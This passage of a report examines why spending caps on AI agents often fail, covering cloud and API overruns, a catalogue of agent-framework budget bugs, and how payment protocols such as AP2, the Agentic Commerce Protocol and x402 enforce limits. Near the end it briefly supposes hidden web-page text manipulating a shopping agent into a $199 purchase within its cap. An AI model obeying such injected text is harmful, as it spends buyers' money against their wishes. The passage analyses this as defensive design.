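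Even a perfectly enforced token budget or cap on model spending would have prevented almost none of this bill, because it would have covered the agent's messages but not the servers. At the hypothetical prices used earlier, a 400-token request to create a server costs one cent to write. If the $6,531 built up evenly over 24 hours, the servers cost about $272 an hour, and they would have kept costing that even if the agent had stopped using tokens.

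An AWS budget would have covered the servers, but its alerts and automatic responses would have come too late because AWS Budgets uses billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. At $272 an hour, a day's delay costs about $6,500, whatever the budget limit. AWS records within minutes that a server has been created, so InfoQ recommends setting alerts on that event. If an alert arrived after five minutes and someone shut everything down within the hour, the bill would be under $300.

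InfoQ also recommends giving each agent its own AWS account and forbidding expensive types of server there. This limits how fast the agent can spend, so less money is lost if a budget takes effect late. The account also needs a limit on the number of servers, since an agent that keeps repeating its setup could create hundreds of cheap ones.

### A $600 limit and an $812 month

In August 2026 a Codex user with a ChatGPT subscription posted on OpenAI's forum about charges from the previous month. The only evidence comes from the user and includes billing records and screenshots. OpenAI staff replied that they were reviewing the case, but did not confirm or dispute the figures.

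The user, dev112 (2026), in *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, listed these limits:

- a usage limit on the subscription, which one Codex session had reached
- a $600 spending limit for the organisation on OpenAI's metered service, where customers pay by the token
- alerts at 80% and 100% of that limit
- a $600 monthly cap on automatic recharges, which charge the customer's card when the prepaid balance runs low

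On 19 July, OpenAI recorded 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on one metered API key, at a cost of about $453. It charged the card three times, totalling $329.25. The July bill came to $812.47, 35% above the organisation's $600 limit. Google also charged the user for Gemini that day, but the user's production application used the same Gemini key, so the user could not tell how much of that bill came from the agent.

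The subscription limit had no effect on the metered charges because OpenAI bills the two separately. The $600 limit should have applied to them, and it is unclear from the account why the total exceeded it. Spending can go slightly past OpenAI's hard limit because usage is recorded late, but 35% is a large overrun to attribute to delay. The user may instead have set a threshold that only sends alerts, without switching on the hard limit. The user doesn't claim a malfunction, only that the limits behaved like notifications. The screenshot of the settings was taken after the bill, so it doesn't settle the question.

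The recharge cap may have worked as designed, since the three charges were well under $600 and may not have triggered it. A prepaid balance limits spending only if it can run out, and automatic recharging replaces that limit with whatever cap applies to the recharges.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that the chief executive of Maxio, a software company, discovered at dinner that a weekend of coding with an agent had cost him $1,000. He had set his token balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it was empty. Many of his staff had spending limits and needed approval to exceed them, but he had no limit.

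### What a cap does against theft

In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. One of its researchers had been running agents on a personal server, and a flaw in the server's login check left it open to the internet for several days. Over three weeks the attacker ran up about $600,000 of usage on publicly available models, according to METR (2026). METR didn't have to pay because the model developer had given it the credits for free.

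Nobody noticed the theft partly because METR wasn't paying, so no bill or exhausted balance revealed it. METR says there was no way at the time to put a spending limit on such a key. Its staff were also used to evaluations that consume huge numbers of tokens and produce odd errors, and not everyone could see rate-limited requests on the internal dashboard. METR has since added spending alerts to keys where it can and started monitoring for unusual use.

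A cap cannot prevent the theft of a key, but it limits how much the thief can spend. The attacker used an average of nearly $29,000 a day. A daily cap of $10,000 would have held the loss over 21 days to about $210,000, apart from overshoot. It would probably also have revealed the problem much sooner, because METR's own requests on that account would have started to fail. It is hard for an organisation with such heavy legitimate use to choose a cap that is low enough to limit losses from theft but doesn't interrupt its evaluations.

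A hard cap is an easier choice for a small company. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in one day on Claude models through Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models. The agency had expected its chatbot to cost under $100, so a hard cap of $100 would have covered the chatbot's expected usage and cut the loss by over 99%. The stolen keys also gave access to every model, although the application was designed to use only Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model. Restricting the keys to Haiku would have made each stolen token cheaper but wouldn't have limited the number of tokens.

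A spending cap limits a thief only if it applies to the stolen key. Suppose a company sends all its requests through a gateway with a $500 limit, but its applications also hold the provider's key. A thief who takes that key can call the provider directly and bypass the limit. If only the gateway holds the provider's key and each application has its own gateway credential, a thief who steals an application's credential is still subject to the $500 limit.

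### Counting every route

Coverage is the share of an agent's possible spending that the software checks against the limit. To work out the most an agent could spend, an operator has to list every route through which the agent can run up charges, including subscriptions, model keys, cloud accounts and paid tools, then add up each route's limit and largest possible overshoot. If one route has no limit, the total has no limit either.

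Suppose an agent can spend money in three ways. The first is a gateway with a limit of $500, which can overshoot by $20. The second is a separate model key with a hard limit of $600, which can also overshoot by $20. The third is a cloud account with a budget of $100, which shuts down its servers automatically, but up to 24 hours late. A policy on that account keeps the cost of running servers below $50 an hour.

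| Route | Limit | Largest overshoot | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | $500 | $20 | $520 |
| Separate model key | $600 | $20 | $620 |
| Cloud account | $100 | $1,200 | $1,300 |
| Total | $1,200 | $1,240 | $2,440 |

The gateway's settings page would show a limit of $500, about a fifth of what the agent could spend. The cloud account has the smallest limit but adds the most to the total, because its budget reacts slowly. Lowering that budget from $100 to $50 would reduce the total by only $50, whereas halving the hourly cost of the servers would reduce it by $600. If the agent doesn't need the separate model key, the operator can cut another $620 by removing the key from every place the agent can read.

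## A catalogue of 63 budget overruns in agent software

The bills described so far became public because they were large enough for a journalist or someone else to write about them. Khan looked for ordinary overruns in the public issue trackers where users of open-source agent software report bugs. His catalogue has 110 entries from 21 projects, dated from 2023 to April 2026. He counts 63 of them as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported overspending with symptoms that others could reproduce. The other 47, which document a missing or broken limit, are 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and 5 borderline cases.

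### How Khan found and checked the cases

Khan began with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity. He kept those that offered a cost or token limit, or had an issue whose title mentioned overspending. He then searched their issue trackers for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". In the larger of two batches, a language model filtered about 950 results, and Khan read those that remained. He included an issue if it contained a stated loss, a description of a specific fault or a maintainer's admission of the general problem.

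Khan published the entries as a dataset, *token budgets catalog* (2026), which also lists 57 issues that he rejected. In one, a user had misunderstood why a question about a 2,000-token document cost 2,000 tokens. Others were duplicates or had nothing to do with cost. The dataset's description wrongly presents 50 of the rejected issues as evidence of missing budgets, although one only corrects the text of a menu.

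Khan labelled 27 entries as bugs that the project had fixed, 55 as unfixed bugs, 7 as problems that maintainers considered inherent or intended, and 21 as feature requests. A second rater, Zahid Hussain, labelled the entries without seeing Khan's labels. Their labels matched in 101 of 113 pairs, or 89%. Given how often each label occurs, they would have agreed about 35% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.894 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.837, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

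The agreement between raters is good, but it does not confirm the figure of 63. The two bug labels cover 82 entries, and Khan describes the narrower group of 63 as an editorial grouping that no single column of the data reproduces. The second rater also worked only on issues Khan had already chosen, so the agreement does not show what the search missed.

Khan also sorted the entries by the mechanism behind the overspending. The raters agreed on the mechanism for only 58 of 110 entries (kappa 0.44). The table shows the kappa for each mechanism and his counts, which cover all 110 entries, including feature requests.

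| Mechanism | Entries | Projects | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Cost that nobody could see | 22 | 9 | 0.78 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 | 0.37 |
| Growing storage | 13 | 5 | 0.53 |
| Missing budget | 12 | 6 | 0.18 |
| Sub-agents spending in parallel | 11 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Ignored provider settings | 6 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Images sent as text | 6 | 2 | 0.65 |

Only the invisible cost and images groups have a kappa above 0.6. Many of the other entries fit more than one group. For example, one framework ignored a user's setting to turn off retries after a timeout, which is both a retry loop and an ignored setting. Khan calls the eight groups exploratory and doesn't rely on the exact counts.

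### Loops that repeat a step

In September 2024, a loop in the coding assistant aider ran up $13.55 in charges for one user. The maintainer fixed it the same day. Two months later, another user reported spending $83 in one day, and someone else described a request that grew from 114,000 tokens to 915,000 after several retries. The retries, and the spending they caused, began when aider hit the provider's rate limit. The maintainer thought the display was at fault, so there is some doubt about what the users actually paid.

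Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cost one user $235 over four days in October 2025 because it kept compacting its conversation. Khan found at least ten similar reports from the second half of that year.

A loop can start without an error. Deep Agents, a LangChain framework, moved large tool results into a file to keep the conversation short. When the agent read the file, that result was also too large, so the framework moved it into a file, and the cycle continued.

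A cap on retries would have stopped aider's loop but not this one, in which every step succeeded. A limit on steps per task would have stopped both, and Claude Code's loop too if the software counted each compaction as a step. A dollar cap on the task would have stopped all three, but only after the user had paid that amount. A monthly cap would probably have done nothing, since $235 is well within what many developers spend in a month.

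A step limit gives little control over cost, however, as Khan's test with a half-cent cap showed. In the test, an agent in LangGraph, another LangChain framework, kept retrying a database query in a loop. With a limit of 20 steps, the agent spent 1.2 times the cap on GPT-4o mini and 8.8 times the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the Haiku run finished before reaching the step limit. Adding up the cost after each call kept spending between 1.05 and 1.7 times the cap.

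In ten runs of CrewAI with a Llama model, the step limit never took effect. The model produced malformed tool requests, and the framework used up its retries and failed before the limit could apply. Such a limit counts only the steps that the framework recognises.

### Costs that the software reported wrongly

In February 2024 a LangChain user found that the framework reported 815 tokens and a cost of $0.00134 for a request that contained about 13,000 tokens. A bot later closed the user's bug report without a fix. In another case, LangChain reported a cost of $0.012 instead of about $0.05 for a request to OpenAI's o3-mini model because it didn't recognise the model's name. The maintainers fixed the error within two days.

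These faults disable any limit that relies on the faulty count, though they don't cause spending. If the software records a sixteenth of the real cost, a $10 cap allows $160. A token limit or alert based on the same count fails in the same way. The provider's hard limit would still cap the bill, because the provider keeps a separate count. No spending limit would have corrected the error, which is a reason to compare the software's total with the invoice regularly.

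### Growing conversations, images and databases

A user of Mastra, a framework for building agents, set a limit of 127,000 tokens on the conversation. Mastra applied the limit when the agent first loaded its memory but not before later calls in the loop, so tool results could push the conversation far beyond it. A maintainer closed the report, commenting that this was "by design for now!" Another user reported that a second model, which watches the agent and takes notes, made a single call of up to 2 million tokens.

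A limit on input size, checked before every call, would have stopped both. A dollar cap on the task would only have limited the bill, and without a reservation it could have let the 2-million-token call through, which would cost $10 at a hypothetical $5 per million tokens.

Shortening the input can remove information the agent needs. A maintainer of smolagents, another framework, decided against cutting long steps automatically because that "would introduce silent errors".

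Images cause a similar problem when software inserts the raw file into the prompt as text. One LangChain user's image came to 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's input limit, and the request apparently failed for that reason. With a model that had a larger limit, the image alone would have cost about $1.27, and the agent would have sent it again at every step. A limit on input size also prevents this.

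Storage overruns can appear on a database bill instead of a model bill. A Mastra user spent over $100 on Upstash, a hosted database, while testing an agent in 20 or 30 conversations. A three-word question had created a huge record. The project responded by adding a warning to its documentation. A limit on record size would have prevented the problem, and a spending cap at the database company would have limited the bill. Khan argues that a dollar cap in the agent's program limits the cost of all eight mechanisms, but a cap on model calls would not have covered this bill or the DN42 servers.

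### Missing limits, ignored settings and parallel agents

In April 2023 a user of AutoGPT, one of the first popular agent programs, asked for a budget per session with a soft and a hard cap. Khan classifies twelve such entries as missing budgets, including some where a limit existed but did not work. In one entry, an example in the documentation of the Pydantic AI framework exceeded its own default token limit. Any hard cap would have limited the losses in this group, and an operator could have set one with the provider without waiting for the project to add it. Khan's remedy, a budget type that a compiler checks, also suits this group best.

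When a framework ignores a setting, the limit needs to be enforced outside the framework. For example, if it accepts a maximum response length but never passes it to the provider, the provider won't apply it. A gateway that adds the setting to every request would fix this, while a budget for the whole task would only cap the cost.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, made 123 calls to Anthropic's Opus model in 16 minutes with no cap, costing $4.85. The project declined to change this. Khan lists the case under parallel sub-agents, although it fits "missing budget" just as well. At about four cents a call, a $1 session cap would have stopped it after roughly 25 calls, or a little over three minutes.

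When several agents spend at once, such a cap holds only if the program reserves part of the budget before each call. Khan ran three agents at the same time with a shared cap of $0.0006 and calls that cost $0.00023 each. Without reservations, the agents spent $0.00069 in each of the 30 trials. With reservations, the program admitted one agent and refused the other two, and spending stayed under the cap every time.

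A limit on the number of agents directly stops them from multiplying, but it can also stop useful work. One Codex user reported that the agent had started 24 sub-agents over nine rounds and closed only 14. The others still counted toward the limit, so from the fourth round on Codex could not start any more. A maintainer closed the report as "by design".

### How common overruns are

Khan searched for failures in projects he had chosen partly because they had reported failures, so the catalogue can show that the same problems recur in independently developed software, but not how often agents overspend. LangChain's projects account for 33 of the 110 entries, which may only mean that they have more users. Entries rose from 18 in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and their users also grew, so Khan doesn't treat the increase as evidence that overruns are becoming more frequent.

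Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but his sample was unlikely to include one, because users rarely report charges they avoided. He also notes that projects usually fixed these bugs within days, but that applies only to the 27 fixed bugs, and twice as many remained unfixed.

To check whether his search terms had created the pattern, Khan took 20 other projects from the most popular results for "LLM agent". He collected 3,461 issues, read 186 of them and found 63 that qualified, coincidentally the same number as the confirmed incidents in the main catalogue. They came from 12 of the 20 projects, and the four main mechanisms appeared again. This is evidence that overruns aren't peculiar to the original 21 projects. But Khan classified these issues alone and had read the full discussion for only about 25 of the 63. The 12 projects each had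 at least one qualifying report, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agents or users affected.

### How large the losses were

Most entries give no dollar figure. The largest documented loss is 2,000 euros, about $2,150, which a user of Danswer, an open-source workplace search assistant, spent in a few days. That is a third of the original DN42 bill. The dataset gives no cause, and Khan files the loss under missing budgets. He warns in his introduction that a retry loop can cost thousands of dollars, but most of the retry-loop losses he records are far smaller, such as the $235 in Claude Code.

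Articles about runaway agents often cite a much larger figure, $47,000, from a story in which four LangChain agents kept exchanging messages for eleven days. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* attributes the story to GetOnStack, which had a commercial interest in it because the company was developing a platform to prevent such failures. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces it to a Medium post that the website Tech Startups picked up in November 2025.

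The retellings also differ on how the company found out. In *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a first-person version republished by Data Party THU, the team watched its bill rise from $127 in the first week to $18,400 in the fourth. In Anhaia's version, nobody noticed until the monthly invoice arrived. The loss may have happened, but the source is too weak to support the exact figure or any conclusion about which limit would have prevented it.

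## Payment caps for agents that buy things

An agent that shops for someone can spend far more on purchases than on tokens, and token budgets don't cover those purchases. In November 2026, Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up* reported that Meta's Muse and other personal assistants had begun buying things for cardholders in recent weeks, although such payments were still few. Payment companies have designed caps for these agents, and most of the caps take effect before the money moves.

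### How a card payment goes through

A card payment has two stages, authorisation and settlement. During authorisation, the shop's payment processor sends the amount through the card network to the issuer, the bank that issued the card, which approves or declines it within seconds. If the issuer approves, it usually places a hold on the amount, which reduces what the customer can spend elsewhere. Settlement often comes a day or more later, when the shop submits the final amount and the money moves.

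A hold works like the reservations described earlier for model calls, but it rarely ties up more money than the purchase requires, because the price is usually known in advance.

A spending limit is stronger when the card issuer declines purchases that exceed it than when a program adds up the spending afterwards. If a program reads the card statement the next morning and finds a $600 order against a $200 limit, the owner has to return the goods or dispute the charge. The owner avoids this if the issuer declines the order. The issuer's check also runs on the bank's computers, where a manipulated agent can't change it.

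The settled amount can still differ from the authorised one. Restaurants in some countries authorise the bill and add the tip later. Hotels and petrol stations often authorise an estimate, exchange rates can move before a foreign purchase settles, and some small payments go through without a request to the issuer. If an issuer counts only authorised amounts towards a $200 cap, a restaurant could authorise $190 and settle $220. An operator who needs a firm limit has to leave a margin or restrict the card to shops that charge a fixed total.

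### Google's signed permissions

An ordinary authorisation request gives the issuer the amount and the shop, but not the buyer's instructions to the agent. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply that information. It has since released version 0.2, which lets an agent pay while the buyer is away, and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards.

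AP2 uses two signed permissions, called mandates. The shop receives one that covers what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the payment receive one that covers how much it may pay. If the buyer is present, they sign for the exact cart. If they will be away, they sign an "open" version that contains limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" version for a particular purchase. The companies that check the purchase compare the two versions.

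In AP2's published sample, a buyer wants one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The first permission specifies the shoe, the quantity and the shop. The second sets a maximum of $200, specifies the same shop and expires after an hour. The agent finds the shoes for $199 and signs for the purchase.

The agent drafts these limits from the buyer's request. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a separate screen, which no language model may operate, then shows the buyer the draft and collects their signature. The buyer can catch the agent's misunderstandings at this step, but only by reading the draft before signing.

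The credential provider, which supplies the buyer's payment details, checks the amount first. It must compare the purchase with the limits before it releases anything the agent can pay with. The shop checks the items, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that cart. All these checks must run in deterministic code, even at a company that otherwise uses a language model to deal with the agent. If a purchase breaks a limit, the checker must return a receipt with an error. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also lets the shop or the credential provider bring the buyer back to approve the purchase personally.

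AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on an agent's payments, including a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, how often and how many times the agent may pay, the allowed shops, the allowed cards or accounts, and the dates. Without a total budget, an agent allowed to pay up to $200 a month for twelve months could spend $2,400. A total budget of $1,000 would stop it after five payments of $200.

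The document is unclear about units, which could lead to expensive mistakes. It defines the range in cents, and the sneaker sample uses 20000 for $200. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. The budget field has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If a developer enters a budget of 20000 in cents and the checker treats it as dollars, the agent can spend $20,000 instead of $200.

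The limit on the number of payments is also ambiguous. A payment passes if the "current occurrences" do not exceed the maximum, so a checker that counts only earlier payments would allow a thirteenth payment under a limit of twelve.

To enforce a total budget, the checker also needs a record of every earlier payment, which it doesn't need for a limit on one payment. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present*, documentation for a service that checks agents' actions, lists merchants, payees, amount ranges and dates as the AP2 limits the service verifies, but not the total budget.

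### A single-use token from OpenAI and Stripe

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe, sets a spending limit for each purchase. The platform that runs the agent sends the buyer's card details to the shop's payment provider, along with an "allowance". Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists the allowance's fields as a reason, a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time. The provider returns a token that the shop can use to collect the payment.

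OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a payment token that works once, up to a maximum amount and before an expiry time. The token is tied to one order at one shop, so a thief could do little with it. The buyer approves the purchase first, so the maximum applies to an order the buyer has already seen.

Adyen, a payment company that supports the protocol, gives "one_time" as the value of the reason field. The allowance therefore limits the cost of each purchase but not the number of purchases. An agent that places twenty orders needs twenty tokens, and a buyer who wants to cap the total needs another way to do it.

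### The card networks' schemes

Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers agents and authenticates them before they pay. In 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the buyer allowed, and published the specification and sample code for anyone to use. According to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, a chain of signatures runs from the credential provider to the user, then to the agent. Each company in the chain sees only the parts it needs.

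The buyer's limits are almost the same as in AP2. A draft published by the IETF, which develops internet standards, lists them as merchants, items, payees, amount ranges, budgets and recurrence. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* names AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points that its members will evaluate and develop further, so the details of both may change.

Mastercard presents Verifiable Intent largely as evidence. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes a proof that travels with the payment and is meant to make disputes faster to resolve. This evidence helps the buyer after a bad payment, but it prevents one only if some company checks the payment against the buyer's limits during authorisation and declines it. In its account of AP2, PayPal expects issuers and networks to keep using their standard risk models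 and to treat the signed permission as extra context. An issuer that works this way could approve a payment over the buyer's limit if no one earlier in the chain had refused it.

Visa has a programme called Intelligent Commerce and a Trusted Agent Protocol. Rai (2026), in *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules*, reported from a conference in India that the protocol helps merchants verify an agent's identity and find out what it may do. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reported that both networks had released tools for managing agent risks and were working on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with the payment company Ant International. Checking identity keeps impostors out, but a verified agent can still overspend.

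### Stablecoin payments and wallet limits

x402 is a protocol for paying websites in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. The seller's server answers a request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs a payment and sends it back. Fireblocks, a company that provides digital-asset wallets, lists what a common type of payment contains: the payer, the payee, the amount, the earliest and latest valid times, and a number that the wallet uses only once. A service called a facilitator checks the payment before the server fulfils the request and then submits it to the blockchain. Cloudflare notes that the facilitator never holds the money.

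In the basic "exact" scheme, the seller receives exactly the amount the buyer's wallet signed for. A second scheme, "upto", suits purchases whose final price isn't known in advance. In an example from Polygon, a blockchain network, the buyer authorises up to $0.05 for a model's reply of at most 4,096 output tokens, and the seller then charges for the usage it measured. The buyer can't be charged more than $0.05, but relies on the seller to measure usage correctly within that limit.

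One such signature can also cover many payments. Verges's *Sign once, settle many times with x402* describes a $1 authorisation that pays for a hundred messages at a cent each. A dishonest seller could take the whole dollar after the first message, so a buyer should authorise only as much as they would accept losing to that seller.

All these limits apply to one signature at a time. The simplest limit on the total is the wallet's balance, since a wallet holding $200 can't pay out more than that unless it is refilled. Payment providers can offer finer limits. Dakota, whose agent permissions are in beta, has caps for each payee and for all payees together over a period of time. It counts scheduled payments before they go out, so an agent can't exceed a cap by scheduling one payment and making another.

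Dakota also explains that caps for each payee aren't enough because every new payee brings a new budget, as every new agent does when a gateway sets separate limits for each agent. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the permission also has an overall limit on the amount or the number of payments.

| Design | Who sets the cap | What it can limit | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
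| AP2 | The agent drafts it and the buyer signs | Amount, total, number of uses, shops, items, dates, expiry | Credential provider, shop, payment processor | Error receipt, or the buyer has to approve in person |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The agent's platform, for an order the buyer approved | Amount, shop, checkout session, expiry, one use | The shop's payment provider | The token doesn't cover the charge |
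| Verifiable Intent | The buyer signs it | Amount, total, recurrence, merchants, payees, items | Depends on who reads the record | Evidence for a dispute, or a refusal if someone checks in time |
| x402 | The wallet's owner | Amount, payee, valid times, one use of each signature | Facilitator and blockchain | The payment doesn't settle |

### A $200 cap, a $205 total and a timeout

Suppose a buyer tells an agent to spend at most $200 on a jacket. The agent finds one for $180, and shipping brings the total to $205.

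If the buyer typed a card number into the agent's settings, the $200 limit appears only in the agent's instructions. The issuer checks a $205 purchase against the card's credit limit, which may be $10,000, and approves it. The $200 is therefore an advisory budget, and the credit limit is the hard cap.

If a buyer sets a $200 limit and the total with delivery comes to $205, the result depends on the payment protocol. Under AP2, the payment permission covers the amount of the whole transaction, so the credential provider must refuse the charge. The agent can then choose slower delivery for $15, which brings the total to $195, or ask the buyer to approve the higher price. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a token with a $200 maximum doesn't cover the charge either. An x402 wallet that holds $200 can't pay $205, but one that holds more will pay unless its own software checks the price against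 the limit.

The refusal depends on checking the final total, because a program that compared only the jacket's price with the cap would approve the purchase at $180 and miss the shipping. The same can happen with an ordinary card if the shop authorises $180 and adds the shipping later.

Suppose the agent chooses the slower delivery, submits a payment of $195 and gets no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the reply was lost. If the agent tries again and both payments succeed, the buyer has paid $390, though neither payment exceeded the $200 maximum.

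The amount limits in AP2's sneaker sample wouldn't catch this, because they cap each payment but not the total. A separate rule forbids the agent from presenting another open permission until it receives a rejection of the previous one. A timeout is not a rejection, so the agent has to wait or ask the shop what happened. But the rule depends on the shopping agent following it, and AP2's designers elsewhere treat that agent as a potential attacker. It therefore protects the buyer reliably only if the credential provider also records which permissions the agent has used. Read literally, the rule would also block the second of twelve monthly payments, because a successful first payment produces no rejection.

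The Agentic Commerce Protocol uses an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a request it has already received. If the platform repeats its request for a payment token with the same key, the payment provider can return the first token, which works only once, instead of creating another. *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a reference page from the payment company Checkout.com, lists an error for reusing a key with a different request, which a platform would get if it changed the maximum amount between attempts.

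With x402, the agent can safely resend the same signed payment because its one-time number prevents it from settling twice. If the wallet signs a new payment with a new number, both payments can settle.

In all these designs, it is safest to keep the $195 reserved until the agent has confirmed whether the first payment went through. Releasing it too early allows a second payment, while never releasing it wastes that part of the budget if the first payment failed. Formal models of budgets therefore need a rule for refunds after a timeout.

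### Budgets that cover many purchases

Enforcing a monthly budget requires a record of earlier purchases, unlike enforcing a cap on a single purchase. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. The first purchase costs $70, and the next two also fit within the budget. A fourth could exceed it even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. If the first three came to $240, for instance, a $75 order would bring the total to $315.

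To enforce a cap across several payments, someone has to keep a running total. A single credential provider could do this if it handled all the payments, but AP2 lets a buyer allow several cards or accounts under one permission. Its example lists a card and a bank-based payment account. If two providers each counted only their own payments, the agent could spend the full $300 cap through each of them.

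EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind the EMV card specifications, proposed a remedy in a draft published on 1 September. The draft's "Intent Services" would let the companies involved in a payment register the buyer's permission, look it up and update its status before, during and after each purchase. EMVCo says cumulative budgets may need such a shared record. The public could comment until 30 September, and no company has to adopt the draft.

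A shared record would limit spending only if each purchase updated it before the next one was checked. Under AP2's budget rule, the checker compares the new amount plus all earlier ones with the maximum, then adds the new amount to the running total after approval. As with model calls, the comparison and the addition have to happen in one step, or two simultaneous orders could both pass and together exceed the maximum.

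### Payments that bypass the permission

A signed permission covers only the shops and platforms that support it. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online shopping by agents, treats AP2 as an optional extension that is active only when both the shop and the agent's platform declare support. If an agent can also pay without AP2 at a shop that doesn't support it, the buyer's $200 limit has no effect there.

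Many consumers currently take that unprotected route by giving their card numbers directly to assistants, according to Mint, and banks differ in how they respond. Agents use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup when customers allow it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that use its customers' card details. Executives at other large banks told Mint that it was difficult or impossible to spot the bots and shut them off.

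Blocking an agent's purchases amounts to a cap of zero, which prevents overspending but also stops purchases the customer wanted. A separate card with a low limit would be more useful for delegating small purchases. The issuer enforces the limit at every shop that requests authorisation, whether or not the shop supports agents, although tips and late changes can still push the final charge above it.

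### Bad purchases within the limit

A cap limits the amount of a purchase but doesn't check its quality. In *Who Said 'Buy'?*, the payments lawyers Wagner and Mushahwar describe a consumer who asks an assistant to find the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. If the shoes cost $90 and the cap was $200, the purchase would pass every check on the amount.

Such losses add up without setting off an alarm. Suppose a company's agent places 500 orders a month at an average of $60 and gets 2% of them wrong. The company spends about $600 a month on things it doesn't want, though no order comes near a $200 cap. To notice the errors, someone would have to compare the deliveries with the requests.

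Limits on items can prevent some of these errors. AP2's checkout permission can list the exact products the buyer will accept and their quantities. In one of its examples, the buyer wants a pair of shoes in either of two styles, plus a pair of socks. A cart with one pair of shoes and the socks passes, but a cart with both pairs of shoes fails. This works when the buyer knows the product. It doesn't work for a request like "the best deal on running shoes", where the buyer wants the agent to find the product. When a request doesn't name a specific product, AP2 lets the shop decide whether to require the buyer's confirmation.

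Attackers can also exploit the freedom that a permission leaves the agent. A web page could contain hidden text that manipulates the agent into buying a worthless item for $199. If the permission names the product and the shop, the text can't change either. If it specifies only "running shoes, under $200", an attacker who runs a shop can collect the $199 without breaking any limit. A list of approved shops would exclude the attacker, but also honest shops that the buyer hasn't heard of.

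A seller that knows a buyer's cap can also set its price accordingly. AP2 reduces this risk by sending the amount limit to the payment companies, while the shop receives only the permission that covers items and merchants. But the payment processor may also see the payment limits, and a shop can act as its own processor. By then the shop has already signed the price of that order, so it could use the information only against the same buyer's next order.

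Wagner and Mushahwar ask what happens when someone alters a company's instructions to its agent before a payment goes out. A list of approved payees would block payments to a new account, but an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier would still pass if it stayed under the cap.

The surest protection against a wrong purchase is to let the buyer approve the final cart. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported that shoppers still wanted to make the last click themselves. Requiring approval gives up the main advantage of an agent that can act alone, such as being able to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. A reasonable compromise is for the buyer to approve expensive or unfamiliar purchases and let the agent handle cheap, repeated ones, where a mistake costs little.

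### Who bears the loss

Existing payment rules depend on whether the cardholder authorised a payment, which is hard to determine when an agent makes the payment. In the United States, federal rules limit a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. If a consumer gives someone their debit-card details, that person's payments generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that they no longer are.

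Regulators wrote those rules with human users in mind. A bank could argue that a customer who gave an assistant a card number authorised everything it bought, including a $600 order when the customer had set a $200 limit. The customer could reply that the assistant had authority to spend only up to $200 and that the rest was unauthorised. A signed permission would help the customer prove the limit. Without one, the bank has only the customer's word or a chat log. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

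The card networks' rules don't clearly settle who is responsible either. At a conference in October 2026, Visa's country manager for India, Rishi Chhabra, said that the existing rules "weren't defined for the agent world" and that the industry would have to decide who is responsible. Lukka (2026), in *BFSI Summit*, also reported a proposal from Nirav Kamdar, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, that the customer could bear the loss if they failed to set suitable limits, and the regulated company responsible for the agent could bear it if the agent exceeded clear limits. Mint reported that the US Treasury was asking banks about AI and payments.

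Kamdar's proposal would give customers a reason to set limits but leave them with most of the losses described above. The buyer of the unwanted running shoes set a limit of $200, and the agent stayed within it. Under Kamdar's rule, the case would depend on whether "the best deal" was a clear enough instruction, and the cap has no bearing on that.

The designs divide up some of the work of handling disputes but do not settle who bears the final loss. OpenAI's specification leaves refunds and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after a complaint) to the shop and its payment provider. AP2 produces signed records that all sides can use as evidence, but its specification does not cover how disputes are resolved. An x402 payment has no card issuer that could reverse it, so once it settles, a buyer who wants the money back generally depends on the seller to refund it. This makes a spending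 limit more important for an x402 wallet than for a card.

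## Whether agents know how much budget they have and need

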